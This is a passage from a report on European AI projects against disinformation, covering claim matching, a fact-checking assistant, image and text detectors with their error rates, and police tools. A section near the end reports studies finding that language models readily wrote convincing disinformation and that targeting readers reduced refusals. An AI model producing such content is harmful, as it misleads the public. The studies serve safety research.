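DisAI-AMPLIFIED later replaced the separate parts with a single model. KInIT's *V3.3 Výsledky experimentov a overenia metód* (2026), the project's report on its experiments, describes a paper then under review, *One Epoch is Enough*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a general model for text and images, by training a small set of added weights for one pass through the data. On M3-Check, the correct fact-check came first for up to 79.85% of posts. This figure isn't comparable with the 63.1% above because M3-Check has only about 18,000 fact-check articles, far fewer than MultiClaim. With about a quarter of the training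 data, the model still beat a version of Qwen3-VL built for search.

### Explaining a match

Explanation methods show which words in a post and a claim led a model to match them, but different methods can highlight different words. AutoXAI automatically searches for the explanation method and settings that work best for a given model, task and dataset. KInIT's *Explainable AI* describes early experiments on three tasks with a single method, which traces a model's output back through its layers to the input. *o-MEGA* (2025) applies this search to claim matching and credits the original AutoXAI framework to Cugny and colleagues (2022).

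An explanation can be faithful to what the model did yet make little sense to a person, or the reverse. The tool in *o-MEGA* therefore needs a rule for what counts as a good explanation before it can search for one. According to CORDIS, which again gives no figures, the automatic search found methods that balance the two qualities. That would make AutoXAI useful to developers, but it doesn't show that the explanations help fact-checkers work faster or make fewer mistakes.

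### A chat assistant for fact-checkers

DisAI-AMPLIFIED also built a chat assistant around claim matching. It retrieves similar fact-checks, drops the irrelevant ones, summarises the rest and suggests a verdict, which KInIT's *V3.2 Metódy, časť 2* (2026) calls provisional. The user can then ask follow-up questions, which the assistant answers using a web search. The fact-checkers whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed had wanted help with finding evidence but not with verdicts.

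Web search adds the risk that an assistant will rely on sources that aren't credible. KInIT tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims, each phrased once as a fact-checker would ask about it and once as a believer would. Most of the assistants' statements matched the sources they cited, but the sources weren't always credible. Perplexity's were the most credible. KInIT's own assistant therefore filters and reorders search results by credibility.

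The team tested the assistant in 1,000 conversations in ten languages, in which a language model played the fact-checker, and separately with six professional fact-checkers. According to KInIT, the filter eliminated every statement that relied on a disinformation source. This is less impressive if the test used the same credibility ratings as the filter, which seems likely. The professionals rated the assistant highest for helping them check claims, lower for trustworthiness and lowest for handling incomplete or unclear information. They also noticed that it drifted off topic and contradicted its earlier answers. The simulated fact-checkers missed these problems, so simulations alone aren't enough to test the tool, but six people are too few to establish how useful it is.

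### The right to collect posts

Facebook's and Instagram's terms of service prohibited automated collection when the team built MultiClaim. Pikuliak and colleagues acknowledged that they might have broken these terms. They argued that they collected only public posts visible without logging in, and that research on disinformation couldn't leave out two of its main channels. In their view, the public interest justified minor harm to the platforms.

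The people who wrote the posts hadn't consented either. The team left out the posts' web addresses, limited access to researchers and let users ask for their posts to be removed. It kept the full text because platforms delete some flagged posts, which would otherwise have shrunk the dataset over time. As a result, MultiClaim can preserve a post that is no longer online. The team admitted that someone could still find an author through a text search or the original fact-check.

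By 2025, Peng and colleagues had a new legal argument for continuing to use MultiClaim. They read Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act as permitting research on very large platforms if it concerns systemic risks, and Recital 83 as counting disinformation among those risks. This is their interpretation, not a court's, and it does little to settle whether the original collection was lawful. It also wouldn't cover a commercial product built on the data, or the Telegram posts in the SemEval test unless Telegram counts as a very large platform.

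Collecting more pairs in the same way has become harder. The warnings depend on a fact-checking programme run by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. In June 2025 Google said it would stop showing ClaimReview labels in search results, so fact-checkers have less reason to add them. Neither decision ended the warnings in Europe or removed existing labels. The newest posts in the SemEval data are from March 2024, before both changes.

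## Checking media, generated text and campaigns in vera.ai and VIGILANT

vera.ai built or improved tools for examining a post itself, which journalists have to do when claim matching finds nothing. Eight of its 14 partners were research institutions, according to KInIT's *vera.ai*. They included KInIT, the coordinator, CERTH, and the universities of Sheffield, Naples, Urbino and Amsterdam. The media partners were AFP, Deutsche Welle (DW) and the European Broadcasting Union. The industry partners were the Athens Technology Center (ATC) and the Bulgarian firm Sirma AI, better known as Ontotext. EU DisinfoLab was the only non-governmental organisation.

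KInIT's tasks were to analyse text in many languages and to identify campaigns and narratives. It delivered more on the first task. The final report on the tools, *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025), credits KInIT with two services, a detector of machine-generated text and a search for earlier fact-checks. Ontotext's researchers contributed the feature that groups claims into narratives.

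### A suspect post, step by step

A journalist who finds a post with a photograph and a link to an unfamiliar website can start with the Verification Plugin, a free Chrome extension that AFP maintains. The journalist gives the post's address to the plugin's Assistant, which extracts the text, images, videos and links. The Assistant warns about linked sites with a bad record, looks for matching fact-checks and suggests tools for checking the photograph. If the social network blocks extraction, the journalist can upload the image instead.

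The Assistant also shows six "credibility signals", features of a text that may help a reader decide whether to trust it. Sheffield's services cover news framing, genre and persuasion techniques, DW's covers subjectivity, and KInIT's two services cover the rest. Readers have to interpret these signals, which can mislead. An accurate public health warning, for example, also has to persuade people. In Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues' *Evaluation report* (2025), some testers who tried the persuasion service on their own organisations' articles questioned whether these techniques always indicate an intention to deceive.

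For the photograph, several detection models each estimate how likely it is that AI generated it, and a gauge shows the best score. AFP treats a score of 70% or more as generally reliable. The plugin also reads C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin that some image generators attach. For a video, the keyframe tool extracts stills, which the journalist can use to search for earlier copies online.

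A newsroom team might continue in Truly Media, a platform that ATC and DW developed. Colleagues collect material about a story in a shared folder, discuss it and run some of the same detectors. KInIT's text detector gives a score from 0% to 100% for a whole article or a selected passage. A speech detector from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute marks the parts of a recording that are more likely to be synthetic. The journalists then label the item "pending", "unclear", "verified" or "fake" themselves.

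The Database of Known Fakes, which Ontotext runs, held about 190,500 claims in August 2025, slightly fewer than the number of fact-checks in MultiClaim. Users can search it by keyword, concept or similar image, and can translate their search terms. It also groups similar claims from different languages and puts each group on a timeline, so a journalist can see when a story first appeared and where it resurfaced.

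It is harder to find out whether the accounts spreading a post are working together. The plugin's old tool for this stopped working after X restricted access to its data in July 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its own research tool, in August 2024. AFP rebuilt the plugin's tool to analyse posts that users capture with a separate program while browsing X or TikTok. CooRTweet, a program from Urbino, then looks for accounts that share the same links, hashtags or messages in a coordinated way. CooRTweet can only find coordination within the captured posts. Fans and political campaigners also coordinate, so someone still has to judge whether the accounts are deceptive. EU DisinfoLab developed a scale for this that scores a campaign from 0% to 100% on 50 indicators.

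### What happened to the fact-checkers' feedback

The partners planned for the models to adapt to new kinds of disinformation by learning from feedback collected as fact-checkers routinely checked posts. After the first year, CORDIS reported that this system was in place.

According to the final reports, testers found errors over six rounds of evaluation, AFP passed them on, and the research partners changed the models or the interface. The closest thing to an automatic loop is a store of earlier detections. When an image scores 70% or more, the plugin saves the result and shows it to anyone who later submits a similar image. This is useful because detectors do worse on copies that social networks have compressed or resized.

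But a false alarm can also enter the store and then mislead everyone who checks a copy of the same photograph. Teyssou and colleagues called this problem "only partially resolved" in September 2025. They were still looking for a way to collect corrections from users, which was the intended purpose of the feedback system.

### How often the image detectors are wrong

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, tested the image detectors in July and August 2025 on 2,691 images, half of them fake. Teyssou and colleagues report these results for four of the detectors at the 70% threshold.

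| Detector | Developer | Fake images flagged | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | Naples | 20% | 2% |
| ITW RINE | CERTH | 53% | 3% |
| ITW SPAI | CERTH | 55% | 6% |
| B-Free, multi-generator version | Naples | 65% | 5% |

LDM was the main detector available to the plugin's users, and it missed four out of five fakes. AFP kept the other three detectors for testing within the consortium because it was more worried about false alarms than missed fakes.

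That caution looks right, because far fewer than half of images outside a test set are likely to be fake. If 100 out of 1,000 images were fake, the B-Free detector would flag 65 of them and about 45 of the 900 real images, so roughly four in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Showing the best score from several detectors adds to the false alarms, since any one of them can cause one.

Such an error caused confusion during the 2024 US election campaign, when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photograph of a rally in Detroit. The photograph was real, but a detector from a US academic project flagged it as AI-generated, and a human checker corrected the result only after 24 hours. One of vera.ai's experimental detectors, which AFP hadn't released, made the same mistake. The broadcaster France 24 used the public version's low score as a clue that the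 photograph was probably genuine. The conclusion was correct, but a low score from a detector that misses most fakes is weak evidence. AFP designed the plugin to expose fakes and doesn't recommend it for proving that an image is authentic.

### Users, and the tools that still run

The plugin had 57,000 weekly users in February 2022, according to DW Innovation, and 150,000 in September 2025, according to Google's extension store. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* gives a figure above 160,000 for early 2026. Based on the plugin's own logs, the AI tools seem to be used much less. At the end of the project, the keyframe service received about 5,500 requests a month and the credibility signals about 1,300. Many of the weekly users probably have the plugin installed but don't use it much, or use simple functions that those two counts exclude, such as reverse image search.

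People who do use the plugin seem to like it. Starting in June 2025, AFP surveyed 72 fact-checkers, journalists and researchers, who rated their overall satisfaction at 3.94 out of 5. The keyframe tool scored highest at 4.44, well ahead of the Assistant (3.56), synthetic image detection (3.44) and deepfake video detection (3.22). The keyframe tool dates from the plugin's launch in 2017, though vera.ai improved it. The respondents chose to take part, and AFP runs the plugin and employs some of them, so the ranking of the tools is more informative than the overall score.

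DW counts 23 tools and services that vera.ai created or improved. Teyssou and colleagues count 23 components built into the plugin and Truly Media, which may not be the same 23. The consortium had produced 89 scientific publications by mid-September 2025, according to Spangenberg and Gentil.

AFP has promised to keep the plugin free, and Sheffield has promised to support the Assistant for at least three years after the project. Truly Media is a commercial product whose customers include Reuters. ATC and DW still had to agree licences before moving the research components into its regular version. Ontotext planned to keep a public copy of the Database of Known Fakes with selected content, mainly to show potential customers what it can do. The project's coordinator says in CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools* that the partners have continued to support the tools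 since the project ended.

### KInIT's text detector in use

The user tests of KInIT's text detector were small and had mixed results. In June 2025, ten media professionals and researchers examined a Spanish article that the organisers had generated with ChatGPT, about a coming ban on almond milk. The testers were suspicious but couldn't decide whether it was authentic, while the detector correctly identified it as machine-generated. In another test, the detector gave the text of an already debunked post a score of 76%, in line with about a dozen other online detectors. This agreement is encouraging, but similar detectors can make the same mistake.

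A third case exposed a fault in the interface. An AFP fact-checker wanted to know whether a Russian website was a real news outlet. The detector gave the text an overall score of 0%, indicating that a human wrote it, yet the interface highlighted several sentences as suspicious. The highlighting relied on a separate sentence-level score of 55.46%, which users couldn't see. Teyssou and colleagues considered the overall score more accurate and wanted further tests to find a clearer explanation for users.

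The testers also doubted that machine-generated text is a key sign of deceit, because honest writers use language models to save time. KInIT's *RobIndAI*, by contrast, treats such text as an indicator of mass-spread disinformation. The testers' point is hard to dismiss, especially because KInIT's definition includes human writing that a language model has heavily modified. Even a correct detection can therefore cast unfair suspicion on an author.

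### Training detectors for many languages

To train a detector, researchers collect human-written texts, generate comparable ones with language models and label each text by its origin. They then fine-tune a smaller language model to tell the two apart. Another approach uses statistics such as how well a language model predicts each word, because machine-generated text tends to be more predictable.

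KInIT's first large dataset for detecting machine-generated text was MULTITuDE, which Macko, Moro and colleagues published in 2023. It has 74,081 news texts in 11 languages, including the output of eight language models. The researchers trained detectors on English, Spanish and Russian and tested them on all 11 languages. Detectors trained on several languages generally did better on new ones, and similarity between languages also affected their performance.

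KInIT then entered detection contests. In *KInIT at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, Spiegel and Macko combined fine-tuned models with statistical measures and set a separate threshold for each language. In *mdok of KInIT*, Macko (2025) used fine-tuned smaller language models and came first in both parts of a 2025 contest, separating human from machine text and classifying different mixtures of human and AI writing.

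RobIndAI, which KInIT conceived as an extension of VIGILANT, focuses on Central Europe. Its benchmark, Macko and Kopal's *CEAID* (2025), covers Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. It has 132,168 training texts and 55,930 test texts, drawn from news articles and social media. There weren't enough Slovak or Slovene social media posts for training, so the researchers used those two languages only to test how detectors handle languages they haven't seen in training.

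A project report, KInIT's *V3.2 Výskumná správa o optimalizovanej architektúre systému na detekciu strojovo-generovaného textu* (2026), compares three ways to build a detector for the region:

- one model trained on all the languages together
- one model per language, with the average of all their scores as the result
- one model per language, with only the matching model used (for an unfamiliar language, all of them are used)

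The three designs performed almost equally on CEAID, with AUCs within one percentage point of each other for each of the four language models KInIT fine-tuned. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-generated text a higher score than a random human-written one. On the two kinds of text combined, averaging came first with two models and last with the other two, so a tie is a fairer reading than KInIT's conclusion that averaging was best. KInIT based that conclusion on averaging coming first with three of the four models, which is true only for social media posts.

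A second experiment tested how well detectors could identify which of seven language models, if any, had produced each of a set of news articles in 18 languages. It combined the detectors' outputs by vote instead of averaging their scores. With mdok, the matching detector reached a macro F1 of 0.89, against 0.83 for a vote of all the detectors. A single mdok model from an earlier study, trained on all 18 languages, had reached 0.94 on the Central European ones, but with a different amount of training data.

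KInIT recommends the matching-detector design for practical use. It processes a text about as fast as a single model, and developers can add a language without retraining the other detectors, although storing a model for each language takes five to seven times as much memory. The evidence that the design is also more accurate is weaker because, as KInIT acknowledges, nobody has yet compared it with a single fine-tuned model on equal training data.

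### Newer models and false accusations

The texts in CEAID come from systems such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Vicuna and an early Gemini, so none of these results show how the detectors would handle text from the models people use in late 2026. The comparison of the three designs may still hold for newer models even if the accuracy scores do not.

AUC also doesn't show how often the detector flags human text, because that rate depends on the threshold and AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. Even a very good false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 100 wrongly flagged texts for every 10,000 that people wrote. A journalist who published one of these false alarms could damage the writer's reputation and the newsroom's. According to Teyssou and colleagues, newsroom guidelines generally advise against using an AI detector as the only proof.

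### Will language models write disinformation?

One argument for text detectors is that people can easily get language models to produce false stories. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested ten models on 20 disinformation narratives in English. They assessed whether each article read like real news, supported the narrative and included a safety warning. The models could write convincing articles in support of dangerous narratives, but some did so more often than others. Articles from Vicuna and the Davinci version of GPT-3 rarely disagreed with the narratives, while Falcon's did so much more often.

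Zugecova, Macko and colleagues followed this in 2024 with a study of disinformation tailored to particular groups of readers. They tested open language models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. The safeguards did not work properly in most of them. Personalisation reduced refusals, although the researchers had expected the combination of false content and targeting to trigger more.

Both studies measured what models would write, and neither showed that the articles changed anyone's mind. The models they tested are now old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems. The risk from open models lasts longer because people can keep using a downloaded copy after its developer releases a safer version.

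KInIT's researchers have since looked for generated text in actual disinformation. *Beyond speculation* (Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports more generated text in several multilingual datasets after ChatGPT's release. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers had to rely on detectors. But if the detectors wrongly flagged human text at a constant rate, that would inflate every year's figure and couldn't by itself produce an increase. The rise is more reliable than any single year's figure, unless the kinds of text in the datasets also changed.

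### Tools for the police in VIGILANT

VIGILANT adapted this kind of text analysis for police forces investigating disinformation linked to crime. Police need that link because a false statement is usually lawful in the EU unless it forms part of an offence such as fraud or incitement to violence.

Two of VIGILANT's services are public in some form because Ontotext reused them in the Database of Known Fakes. One lets investigators upload exported material, such as a Telegram chat or a set of posts from Facebook, X or TikTok, and converts it into a searchable format. The other finds mentions of 36 types of event in English text, so a user can search a large collection for passages about, for example, an attack.

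Both services can help an investigation but can also pick up lawful speech. An exported chat contains messages from everyone in it, including people who are not suspected of anything. The event types include "Demonstrate", although people have a right to demonstrate peacefully. Uploading selected material is at least narrower than monitoring a whole platform, if the police had a legal basis for obtaining it.

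The main safeguards come from law that applies to any such tool. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression. The Law Enforcement Directive requires police to have a specific, lawful purpose for processing personal data. It also generally bars fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless national law allows them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. An officer should therefore treat a detector's score as a lead to check. The score can't establish that a post is false, that its author meant to deceive or that anyone committed a crime.

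It is unclear how many police forces have used VIGILANT's tools in real cases since the project ended in October 2025. Accuracy would matter even more in these tools than in those for journalists, because a false alarm could put an innocent person under investigation.
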